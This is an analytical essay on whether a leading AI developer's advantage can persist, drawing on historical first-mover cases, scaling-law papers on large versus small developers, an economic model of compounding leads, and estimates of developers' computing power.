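Companies with a new product used to have the market to themselves for much longer. *First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) studied 46 major product innovations in the United States. The average time before competitors entered the market fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for innovations from 1967 to 1986. But a competitor can enter with a much worse product, so a lead in quality may last longer.

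The Dutch company ASML has a lead of that kind, as the only firm to have developed commercial machines that print chip circuits with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Low, Turner and Dean (2026) note in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that this took ASML decades, that each machine has more than 100,000 components and that the company relies on 5,100 suppliers. A rival with the complete plans would still need suppliers able to make the parts, as well as the tacit knowledge that engineers gain through practice and can't easily write down. Low and colleagues take the late 2030s as the starting point for any forecast of when China will make EUV machines on a commercial scale.

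They suggested the mid-2030s for an older type of machine, which uses deep ultraviolet light. About a month later, The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says* (2026) reported that Chinese mass production had already begun, with deliveries planned for the same year. The news makes the mid-2030s look late, although starting production doesn't mean matching ASML's output or quality. ASML's lead in EUV seems safer. China was publicising a breakthrough in EUV too in October 2026, but Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, still considered China far behind.

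Google has stayed ahead in search even though, according to *Is AI Really Eating the World?*, it had no basic technical advantage that others couldn't copy. Every search helped improve the results, so the search engine with the most users improved fastest. People also tend to stay with one search engine, and many use the default.

Social networks have strong network effects, meaning that each user gets more out of the product as others join. Yet MySpace, which had the most users, collapsed soon after Facebook arrived. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) uses this example to show that a whole market can move quickly when switching is easy. Netscape started the web browser market but also lost its lead. Microsoft's Internet Explorer was a flop at first, but it gradually improved and gained users because it came with Windows, as Axios' *AI race's winner might not yet be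 born* (2025) recounts.

In these four cases, leads lasted when rivals had to build something that takes decades, or when the product improved with use. They eroded when customers could easily leave or when a larger company controlled how the product reached them. But people tend to pick such examples because they already know the outcome, and with so few cases it is easy to find a feature that fits them all.

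### Which of these features AI models share

The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman argue that AI could become a natural monopoly, a market that one company can serve more cheaply than two. Railways are an example, because building a line costs a great deal and running one more train costs little. Likewise, training a model is expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. Users also supply data that improves the model and attracts more users, which could make a small lead impossible to overcome.

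Goldstein and Salib reply that a railway's competitor must pay the full price of a second line, whereas an AI developer that waits six months can match the best model for a fraction of its cost. They also think user data matters less than it did, because progress since late 2024 has depended more on reinforcement learning, which uses problems prepared by engineers. According to a summary of research from Harvard, generative AI tools also don't connect their users with one another as Facebook does, and developers find it harder to improve their products using conversations than search companies did using searches.

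These are good reasons to doubt that one company will keep all the customers, but they are weaker evidence about capability. A follower that is always six months behind can compete seriously on price and still have a much less capable model, since time horizons more than triple in six months at the pace METR measured in late 2026. A company whose software is already on most computers, like Microsoft in the 1990s, could also win most of the users with only the second-best model.

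AI models are easier to copy than ASML's machines, because a rival with enough chips can immediately run a downloaded or stolen model, or train its own on that model's answers. But training a new frontier model takes many advanced chips, and making those chips requires machines like ASML's. Bostrom adds that copying could become harder as the gap grows, because a follower that is too far behind may not understand the leader's methods or have the systems to use them.

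None of these earlier technologies could carry out the research needed to improve it. Google's search engine learned from its users, but it couldn't design its own successor. In the 2014 discussion under Grace's post, Christiano saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional unless its abilities changed rapidly. Automated research could bring such a change. It could also weaken the wind in Kokotajlo's comparison, because a company whose private AI systems made most of its discoveries would depend much less on public research. Its lead in time might then last even as progress sped up.

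## What scaling laws predict about the gap between large and small developers

Scaling laws, unlike historical comparisons, can quantify what a developer gains by outspending its rivals, at least for one stage of training. Researchers at MIT FutureTech, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, have used them in two papers to predict whether the gap between large and small developers will grow or shrink. Their answer changed between the papers because it depends on how one measures the gap.

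### What ten times the compute buys

In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token, meaning the next word or piece of a word, in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it does this. It is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The scaling law relates loss to training compute *C*:

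loss = L₀ + A × C^(−α)

L₀ is the irreducible loss, which remains however much compute a developer uses, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows, and the exponent α sets how fast. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) takes L₀ = 1.7, A = 1070 and α = 0.155 from earlier experiments. With that exponent, ten times the compute removes about 30% of the reducible loss, and halving it takes nearly 90 times the compute.

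Suppose a leader has ten times a follower's compute, both use the same methods, and α is 0.15. Both then increase their compute a thousandfold.

| | Follower's reducible loss | Leader's reducible loss | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.30 | 0.212 | 0.088 | 1.41 |
| After both scale a thousandfold | 0.106 | 0.075 | 0.031 | 1.41 |

The difference has fallen by almost two thirds, although the leader still has ten times the compute. The follower's lag in time need not change either. If both developers' compute grows tenfold every year, the follower is always one year behind.

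### A $1,000 developer against a giant

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson chose a much harder case for the follower. Their large developer increases its spending on training about 3.6-fold every year, while a "meek" developer spends $1,000 on a model every time. Both benefit from better chips, which give 1.4 times as much computation per dollar each year. Both also benefit from better algorithms, which make each operation worth 2.8 times as much each year, a rate taken from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). Counting all this, the small developer's effective compute grows 3.9-fold a year and the large one's 14-fold. If both start from the same compute C₀, the difference in loss after *t* years is

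A × (3.9^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × (14^t × C₀)^(−α)

Both terms shrink towards zero, but the large developer's shrinks faster. The difference therefore grows at first, while the large developer pulls away. It then declines, because the large developer has almost no reducible loss left to remove and the small one is still improving. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at about 3.3 years. These are the values the formula gives:

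| Years | Large developer's advantage in compute | Small developer's reducible loss | Large developer's reducible loss | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 times | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.12 |
| 3.3 | 67 times | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 340,000 times | 0.10 | 0.014 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 110 billion times | 0.012 | 0.0002 | 0.01 |

The paper's timeline starts in 2017, the year in which, by its estimate, a $1,000 model was the state of the art. For a budget like GPT-2's, roughly $25,000 to $50,000 in 2019, the advantage should have peaked in the early to mid-2020s. "You can't expect the largest models to stay significantly more powerful for long," Jayson Lynch, one of the three researchers, told MIT Sloan.

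The last row of the table is not realistic, since the large developer would be spending over $100 trillion on one model. But the conclusion doesn't depend on spending that much. When Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson let the growth in spending slow or stop after five years, the difference in loss hardly changed. Changing the exponent has a larger effect. With an older estimate of 0.057, the peak comes later, at about ten years.

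In the same model, the small developer's lag in time grows without limit even as the difference in loss shrinks toward zero. After ten years, the small developer has made the progress that the large one made in just over five, so it is nearly five years behind. After twenty years, it is nearly ten years behind.

A frontier developer's actual rivals are also much richer than the small developer in the model, and they increase their spending too. Their situation is closer to the tenfold example, where the difference in loss shrinks from the start and the lag stays the same.

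### Does a small difference in loss matter?

If its assumptions hold, the scaling law predicts which model will have the lower loss, but it can't show whether a difference of 0.031 matters to users.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson give a formula for how much text an ideal observer would have to see to tell, with 95% confidence, which of two models predicts it better. The observer would need about 30 tokens for the difference of 0.088 in the tenfold example and about 85 tokens, still only a few sentences, for a difference of 0.031.

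They also converted loss into scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, by fitting an S-shaped curve to past results. The gap in scores opens and closes much as the gap in loss does. If a task requires two or five correct answers in a row, the large developer's advantage lasts longer. It may therefore also last longer for AI agents, whose work often consists of long chains of steps.

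Average loss can also hide important abilities. Only a small share of text involves arithmetic, so a model that learns to add correctly barely lowers its average loss. The paper acknowledges this, and adds that an opponent in a contest can look for situations in which the other model is weak.

The paper's data are mixed. On the testing firm Artificial Analysis's leaderboard, models priced between 50 cents and a dollar per million tokens had moved much closer to the best models overall. But cheap models don't necessarily come from small developers, because large companies make cheap versions of their best models. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson had no good figures for training compute, so they also compared models by parameter count. By that measure the gap seemed constant or even growing, and they call the data inconclusive.

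### Measures with a ceiling and measures without one

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), a team that includes all three researchers from the first paper, asked in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* which other measures behave like loss. They compare two developers whose effective compute grows exponentially at different rates. They call a measure "meek" if the gap between the two developers on it eventually falls to zero, and "mighty" if the gap persists.

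They proved that every measure with an upper limit is meek, provided it never falls as compute rises. Both developers follow the same curve towards the same limit, so the leader has less and less room to improve. A measure without an upper limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), subject to a mild condition on the shape of the curve. log(log C) grows extremely slowly. With base-ten logarithms, it rises from 1.30 to 1.40 when compute increases 100,000-fold, from 10^20 to 10^25 operations.

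The theorem concerns a leader whose compute advantage keeps growing, but the same formulas also give the result when the advantage stays at ten times.

| Measure | How it depends on compute | Gap if the leader always has ten times the compute | Gap if the leader's advantage keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | L₀ + A × C^(−α) | Shrinks to zero | Grows, then shrinks to zero |
| Benchmark score | S-shaped curve up to 100% | Grows, then shrinks to zero | Grows, then shrinks to zero |
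| ECI, or Elo rating in some board games | Proportional to log C | Stays constant | Grows without limit |
| Time horizon | Proportional to a power of C | Constant as a ratio, growing in hours | Grows without limit |

The ECI has no ceiling, unlike the benchmarks it combines. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) uses estimates from Epoch AI's data that imply ten times the training compute adds about 15 ECI points at any scale. That is almost twice the average gap since January 2026 between the best open-weight and closed models.

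The gap between two models can shrink in benchmark scores while it grows in time horizons, even when both describe the same ability. Suppose a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. If a model makes a mistake on a share ε of steps, the longest task it completes half the time has about 0.69/ε steps. Fogelson and colleagues treat the error rate as roughly proportional to reducible loss, so in the tenfold example the follower makes 41% more mistakes than the leader. If the leader makes one mistake in 1,000 steps, it can manage tasks of about 690 steps and the follower about 490. If both then cut their error rates tenfold, they can manage about 6,900 and 4,900. The difference in error rates falls by 90%, but the difference in task length grows from 200 steps to 2,000.

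Fogelson and colleagues also published code that applies this to METR's data. It starts a frontier developer and a developer with a fixed budget at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023. The frontier developer's time horizon then doubles every seven months, and the other developer follows the same path at 55% of the speed. The code's constants give these results:

| Years after GPT-4 | Frontier horizon | Fixed-budget horizon | Frontier success on one-hour tasks | Fixed-budget success on one-hour tasks |
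|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 hours | 22 minutes | 51% | 29% |
| 5 | 37 hours | 2.6 hours | 96% | 69% |
| 10 | 14,000 hours | 67 hours | almost 100% | 97% |

After ten years, someone who only needs one-hour tasks done has little reason to pay for the frontier model, but someone with a project that would take a skilled person several years can't use the cheaper one. The numbers are illustrations, not forecasts, and the seven-month doubling time is already out of date.

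### Which measure to use

Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right measure depends on what a person values. They imagine two software engineers who use AI agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants it to be correct. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so this engineer will eventually care little about having the best model. The other wants to hand over the longest possible project and will always gain from a better model.

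An advantage can stop mattering for one purpose and still matter for another. Any cheap smartphone can now beat the world chess champion, so a stronger program is no use to someone who only wants to beat people, though it still beats weaker programs. In games such as Hex and Connect Four, researchers have found that Elo ratings rise by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in training compute. Where that holds, a developer with ten times its rival's compute keeps the same chance of winning as both scale up.

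Some dangerous abilities have a threshold. Once a model can reliably guide a novice through the key steps of making a weapon, further improvement may add little to the danger, and many small developers may reach the same point later. Export controls on chips would then only delay them. Other abilities, such as hacking, have no obvious limit, because an attacker could break into more computers or do it faster. A large developer could keep its advantage in those.

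If a government contract goes to whichever model scores highest, a model with even a tiny lead wins the whole contract. Fogelson and colleagues say their framework can't handle such contests, because the reward depends on rank and not on any one model's score. The compute gap itself may also shrink if revenue from better models stops growing fast enough to pay for more compute, because the leader will then have to slow its spending.

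These results suggest that a leader with a steady compute advantage could keep a wide margin on long projects and in direct contests, but lose it on routine work that a cheaper model already does almost perfectly.

### New methods, secrets and copying

Both papers assume that better algorithms help every developer equally. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested this by training small models with and without some of the main inventions of the past decade. Most inventions saved a modest amount of compute, and the saving seemed about the same at every scale. The exception was the switch to transformers from an older design, the LSTM. It cut the compute needed for a modest level of performance about eightfold, and for a better level 29-fold. If that trend continued up to about 1.3 × 10^22 operations, the compute of a typical notable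 model of 2023, the saving would be about 350-fold.

Such inventions favour divergence, because the developers with the most compute gain the most from them. The evidence is uncertain, since the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters and the 350-fold figure lies far outside the tested range. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found such effects negligible. Even if the effects are large, they only delay convergence on measures with a ceiling. In the formula, they work like faster growth in the leader's compute.

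Keeping methods secret also tends to widen the gap, because followers then progress more slowly. If algorithms improved only 1.5-fold a year for the $1,000 developer and still 2.8-fold for the large one, the difference in loss would peak at 0.37 instead of 0.20. After ten years it would be about 0.26 instead of 0.09.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) examined how much secrets matter by comparing the training compute of 809 models from 2022 to 2025 with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Among smaller models, some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others. At the frontier, however, compute accounted for 80–90% of performance, which suggests that secrets alone are unlikely to keep one developer far ahead. But the study left out reasoning models, which work through a problem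 at length before answering and are where newer secrets are most likely to be. It also relied on outside estimates of the compute used to train several large private models.

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examined whether developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up, and concluded that distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, probably narrows the gap several-fold but doesn't close it. If distillation made a tenfold disadvantage equivalent to a threefold one, the initial difference in the worked example would fall from 0.088 to 0.038. The benefit depends on the test and on the size of the distilled model. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained smaller models on the outputs of its reasoning model R1, a version with 32 billion parameters scored 94% on a mathematics test, against 97% for R1. On a set of graduate-level science questions, it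 scored 62% against R1's 72%, and a version with 1.5 billion parameters scored 34%.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning follows a different curve from pretraining. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time on experiments, mostly with mathematics problems. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, rises with compute along an S-shaped curve:

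R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the share of problems solved at the start, R_max is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For the best method tested, a curve fitted to the first half of a training run predicted the second half well.

A ceiling should favour convergence, but its height depends on the training method. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. A follower that didn't know about this change would stay nine points behind on the test however much compute it bought. The theorem about measures with an upper limit doesn't cover that case, because it assumes that both developers are on the same curve. A secret training method could therefore produce a permanent gap even in a benchmark score, though the Chinese developer MiniMax had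 already published this one.

Pretraining also affects how much a developer gains from reinforcement learning. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models on records of human chess games, then used reinforcement learning to train them on chess puzzles. Models with a lower pretraining loss solved more puzzles after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. A language model trained on mathematical text showed the same pattern. A small lead in pretraining loss could therefore become a larger lead in problem-solving, at least for a while. Most of the runs were too short to show where performance would level off.

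A lead gained this way may cover only a narrow range of abilities. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Qwen and Gemma, on the same mathematics problems. Both became better at mathematics, but many other abilities improved in one model and worsened in the other.

Reinforcement learning also weakens the argument that all models are approaching the same limit. A model that only imitates human text can at best predict it perfectly, but one that learns by trial and error can acquire skills that nobody has written down, and L₀ doesn't limit those. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson say they are unsure whether their conclusion holds for such training.

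### When AI does the research

In MIT FutureTech's models, algorithms improve at a fixed rate. If better AI models speed up research on algorithms, the leader's rate rises first, which makes its lead more likely to grow even if the gap in compute stays the same. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this feedback is not yet strong enough to keep progress accelerating without more people or chips, but that it is getting stronger.

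The effect could be larger if new methods work best at large scale, as the transformer seems to. Ho and colleagues note that better algorithms might then add more capability for a developer with a larger compute budget, even with each developer's compute held fixed. In that case, a large developer that shared every discovery made by its automated researchers would still gain more from those discoveries than its smaller rivals would.

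## An economic model of when a lead feeds on itself

In the scaling-law models, each developer's spending grows at a preset rate. In practice, a lead can help fund its own growth, because better AI earns more money, which buys more chips. Sytsma (2026) modelled this process in *Decisive Economic Advantage* for RAND, an American policy research organisation. The model has two economic blocs, a leader and a follower, in a world where AI can do any job a person can. Sytsma used it to study when the leader's early advantage disappears and when it compounds.

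If the lead compounds, the leader has what Sytsma calls a decisive economic advantage. Imitation, investment and the other forces that usually let rivals catch up then work too slowly to stop the gap widening. The term echoes Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage but concerns only income. Sytsma leaves open whether a much richer bloc could dominate the other politically or militarily.

### Four gaps and the feedback between them

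The model tracks four gaps between the blocs. The technology gap is the difference in how much a unit of work produces, whether a person or an AI does it. The deployment gap is the difference in how much AI labour each economy uses. The hardware gap is the difference in the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run AI, and the capital gap is the difference in all other productive equipment, such as factories and vehicles.

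Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower, and 4.6 means 100 times as much. Doubling a gap squares the ratio. If a gap of 0.69 doubles every five years, the leader goes from having twice as much as the follower to having 4 times as much after five years, 16 times after ten and 256 times after 15.

The first three kinds of advantage all affect income, and so does capital:

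income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

Suppose the leader is 28% ahead in both technology and deployment, which is a gap of 0.25 in each. If the blocs start with equal capital, the leader's income per person is about 42% higher. Its higher productivity then attracts investment, which widens the difference to about 65% once capital has adjusted. Sytsma ran the model both with capital adjusting almost at once and with capital adjusting slowly.

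At the start, an outside advantage pushes the leader ahead for between three months and two years, then fades. After that, the gaps depend only on these parameters:

| What the parameter measures | Symbol | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| How fast the technology gap closes (negative) or widens (positive) by itself | λx | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| How fast the deployment gap closes by itself | λz | −0.36 to −0.09 |
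| How fast the hardware gap closes by itself | λh | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| How much wider use of AI improves technology | β | 0 to 1 |
| How much better technology leads to wider use | ρ | 0 to 1 |
| How much a higher income adds to hardware | μ | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | τ | 0.1 to 0.9 |

If λx is −0.14, for example, half of the technology gap disappears in about five years. Sytsma based the negative ranges on historical evidence, such as how fast research knowledge goes out of date, how fast people adopted smartphones and how long it takes to build a chip factory. The range for μ runs from recent spending on cloud computing, a few tenths of a percent of world output, to a wartime effort of 10%. There is no evidence for β and ρ, so Sytsma gave them ranges from no effect to a very strong one.

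### When hardware is plentiful

If each bloc has enough hardware for all the AI it wants to use, the technology and deployment gaps determine each other:

change in technology gap per year = λx × technology gap + β × deployment gap

change in deployment gap per year = ρ × technology gap + λz × deployment gap

Suppose λx and λz are both negative, so that each gap would close if the other were zero. A deployment gap of 1 adds β to the technology gap every year, because the leader learns from using AI more widely. The follower's catching up removes more as the technology gap grows, and the two effects balance when that gap reaches β ÷ |λx|. A technology gap of this size supports a deployment gap of (β ÷ |λx|) × (ρ ÷ |λz|). If that is more than the 1 at the start, each trip round the loop makes the gap larger. Both gaps therefore grow if

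βρ > λxλz

Sytsma calls this a development flywheel. It requires only that the leader learn from deployment faster than the follower can copy it, so it can happen without AI that improves itself. If λx is positive, a case Sytsma calls an intelligence explosion, a technology gap widens by itself, so the gaps grow whatever the other values are.

### When hardware is scarce

A leader that wants to run more AI than its hardware allows can learn only from the AI it is actually running. The hardware gap then takes the place of the deployment gap in the equation for technology. Hardware itself grows with income:

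change in hardware gap per year = μ × income gap + λh × hardware gap

If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap equals the technology gap plus the hardware gap. Substituting this gives

change in hardware gap per year = μ × technology gap + (λh + μ) × hardware gap

This has the same form as the earlier equation for deployment, with μ in place of ρ and λh + μ in place of λz. The gaps now grow if

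βμ > λx(λh + μ)

This condition is harder to meet, because μ is at most 0.1 while ρ can be as high as 1. But if the leader meets it, the shortage protects its lead, because the follower earns too little to build the data centres it would need to catch up. If capital adjusts slowly, the lead takes longer to widen, but neither inequality changes.

### Four scenarios

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of values, each for a different view of how AI will develop. In the "scaling wall", AI stops improving much and rivals catch up quickly. In the "development flywheel", rivals also catch up quickly, but wider use and better technology strongly reinforce each other. The "stable gap" has moderate values throughout, and the "intelligence explosion" has a positive λx of 0.1.

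| Scenario | Plentiful hardware: βρ against λxλz | Scarce hardware: βμ against λx(λh + μ) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 against 0.0625 | 0.0005 against 0.06 | Gap closes |
| Development flywheel | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 against 0.04 | 0.09 against 0.02 | Gap grows |
| Stable gap | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 against 0.0225 | 0.01 against 0.015 | Gap closes very slowly once hardware is scarce |
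| Intelligence explosion | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 against −0.01 | 0.015 against 0.005 | Gap grows |

The flywheel depends heavily on hardware. With these values, the gaps double about once a year while hardware is plentiful, but only every four and a half years once hardware runs short.

In the stable-gap scenario, only the shortage of hardware prevents divergence. Even then, half of the gap would take about 32 years to close, so it looks almost permanent over Sytsma's 20-year horizon. If μ rose only slightly, from 0.05 to 0.065, the leader would invest enough of its extra income in hardware for the gap to grow.

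### What happened in 4,000 runs

Nobody knows the true values, so Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from the ranges above. The runs covered four lengths of initial advantage and two speeds of capital adjustment, with 500 runs for each combination. Sytsma counted how many runs met the conditions for convergence and how many reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years.

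| Length of initial advantage | Gap closes (fast / slow capital) | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% / 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% / 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% / 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% / 20% | 62% | 58% |

To become 100 times as rich as an initially equal follower, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster for 20 years. At that point, if the leader spends 10% of its income on AI hardware, it spends as much in one year as the follower earns in ten. Using a threshold of 50 times instead of 100 adds only about one percentage point to the share.

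The share of runs that converge stays near 20% however long the initial advantage lasts, because neither inequality includes the size of that advantage. A longer head start only helps a diverging gap become extreme sooner. The remaining runs, a little over a quarter of the total, diverge without reaching a 100-fold gap. In these, the leader is on average only about 30% richer after 20 years, so a bloc can meet Sytsma's definition of a decisive economic advantage while its lead is still small.

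Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λx. Reinvestment in hardware drove another 80, and the development flywheel alone drove two. The flywheel rarely produces such a gap by itself because a leader that keeps deploying more AI soon runs short of hardware. Sytsma's short summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, gives a median time to a 100-fold gap of about 10 years with self-reinforcing technology and 14.5 years without it. The fastest run took about three years.

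### What the follower can do

Sytsma also tested whether the follower could prevent the extreme outcomes. In each test, Sytsma restarted a run when the leader first became five times as rich as the follower, then changed some parameters for the rest of the 20 years. One set of changes, "full-stack denial", represents tight controls on advanced chips combined with limits on the leader's supply chains and data centre construction. Another, "ecosystem containment", represents measures such as technical standards and purchasing bans that keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

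| Response | 100-fold gap avoided, λx positive | 100-fold gap avoided, λx negative |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial often works against a lead that depends on hardware, because it weakens several links in the loop at once. It does little against self-reinforcing technology, partly because Sytsma defined even strong denial as lowering λx by only 0.06, which leaves most positive values positive. The percentages for negative λx come from only about 80 runs, and the leader doesn't retaliate in any of them.

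Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeds about a quarter of the time if it begins early enough. The evidence is weaker in the other runs, because stronger denial raises the success rate from 30% to 93% even at a fivefold gap, and strong denial works about equally well across a range of early starting points.

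### Why so many runs end in a 100-fold gap

Sytsma drew λx from −0.30 to 0.50, with every value equally likely. λx is therefore positive in about 62% of the runs (0.5 ÷ 0.8), which builds in the assumption that a technology lead widens by itself.

The 4,000 runs probably included about 2,500 with a positive λx and 1,500 with a negative one. If so, nearly 80% of the runs with a positive λx reached a 100-fold gap, as did 5% to 6% of the others. The overall share depends mainly on how likely a positive value is. If that chance were 10% and nothing else changed, about 13% of runs would reach a 100-fold gap. If it were 90%, about 70% would. Sytsma doesn't present the shares as probabilities, and describes the results as patterns under idealised conditions, not forecasts.

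The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a short calculation that starts from Eth and Davidson's estimates of how much automation could speed up software research. Software progress has recently been doubling the effective amount of compute every six months, which is growth of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. Sytsma supposes that automated research makes the leader's progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards general technology, and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after the follower has copied what it can:

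0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

Studies of past AI progress give some support to the figure of one half, but Sytsma cites no measurement for the figure of one quarter. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.21, and 41% of draws would be positive. If half of the speed-up stayed, the limit would be 1.05, and 78% of draws would be positive.

The model also misapplies this number. The calculation gives the amount by which the technology gap grows each year while only the leader has automated its research, but the model multiplies that amount, λx, by the existing gap. The two agree only when the gap is 1, which puts the leader about 2.7 times ahead. The model widens smaller gaps more slowly than the calculation implies and larger gaps more quickly, increasingly so as the gap grows. It also keeps widening the lead this way for the full 20 years,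 although a follower a few months behind would soon automate its own research.

Cunningham and colleagues calculated that the feedback from better AI to faster AI research would be self-sustaining only if each additional ECI point raised research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated the actual increase at about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, and so judged that the feedback was not yet self-sustaining. This rough estimate suggests that λx was not yet positive.

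Cunningham and colleagues also distinguish the abilities that help with AI research from those that matter to the wider economy. If AI improved mainly at AI research, the leader's research would speed up without a matching rise in its income. Sytsma's model can't represent this because it uses a single technology variable for both kinds of ability.

Followers may also catch up faster than Sytsma allows. At the fastest rate in Sytsma's simulations, half of a technology gap closes in 2.3 years. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a race to advanced AI in which copying closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, or half of it in six and a half months. Gan chose this rate, rather than measuring it, to fit a scenario in which a follower six months behind needs a year to catch a leader that has stopped. The rate also applies to the capability of the best AI, whereas Sytsma's gap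 is in the productivity of whole economies, which probably spreads more slowly.

Even so, Gan's rate shows how much the result depends on copying. It corresponds to a λx of about −1.28, at which the development flywheel still diverges when hardware is plentiful (0.81 against 0.26) but converges when hardware is scarce (0.09 against 0.13). Sytsma adds that catching up may get easier as the gap widens, since the follower has more to copy. A gap that grows without limit in the model would then level off at a very large but finite size.

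### From blocs to single models

Sytsma's model has only a leader and a follower, but real countries can trade with many others. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) gives the example of the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output. Even if larger economies grew faster, the other countries could trade with one another and together outgrow it. To pull away from everyone, a country or trading bloc would need more than half of world output.

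Trade also spreads technology. An American AI could tell German workers how to build better robots in existing German factories, which would leave the robots and much of the know-how in Germany. If several American companies competed to sell this service, the German firms might keep most of the gains. In Sytsma's terms, the leader would have less extra income to spend on hardware. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest, but only if it made a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

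Sytsma also assumes that AI can replace people in every job and that its owners keep control of it. While people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to output, so a lead in deployment takes longer to become a lead in income.

Even a 100-fold income gap between two blocs would not mean that one AI model was dominant, since different models within the richer bloc could keep taking the lead. In the summary *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma argues that a leader may not need to have the best model, because winning in deployment and infrastructure could be enough. But in the equations, every feedback loop includes better technology. When λx is negative, a hardware lead compounds only if the leader learns from using more AI and its technology pulls ahead as a result.

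A single company can also benefit from the hardware loop. Cunningham and colleagues consider it self-evident that AI companies already use the revenue from better models to buy more chips. But a company's rivals have more ways to keep up than Sytsma's follower, whose hardware depends on its own income. A developer that falls behind can raise money from investors who expect it to recover, or pay for chips with profits from its other businesses.

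## Who holds the computing power and how far it decides the lead

Such outside money has kept several developers well supplied with chips. At the end of 2025, OpenAI probably had more computing power than any other developer, but only about one and a half times as much as Anthropic in third place. These estimates come from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which covers the chips that five American developers own or rent for research, training and serving customers.

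| Developer | Computing power, December 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. Epoch converts other chips by comparing their peak number of simple operations per second (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026), so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100s. The conversion ignores other differences, such as memory.

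OpenAI's figure is among the more reliable ones because the company has disclosed how much electricity its chips can draw. That capacity was about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew 17-fold over those two years. For the other developers, Epoch relies more on spending, company filings, analysts' estimates and its own study of data centres. It then runs a model many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and the range covers the middle 90% of the results. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips between AI research and other uses.

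### Owners and tenants

Google owns about five million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. That puts the total at about 20 million, of which the five developers in the table use less than a third. Ownership is becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024.

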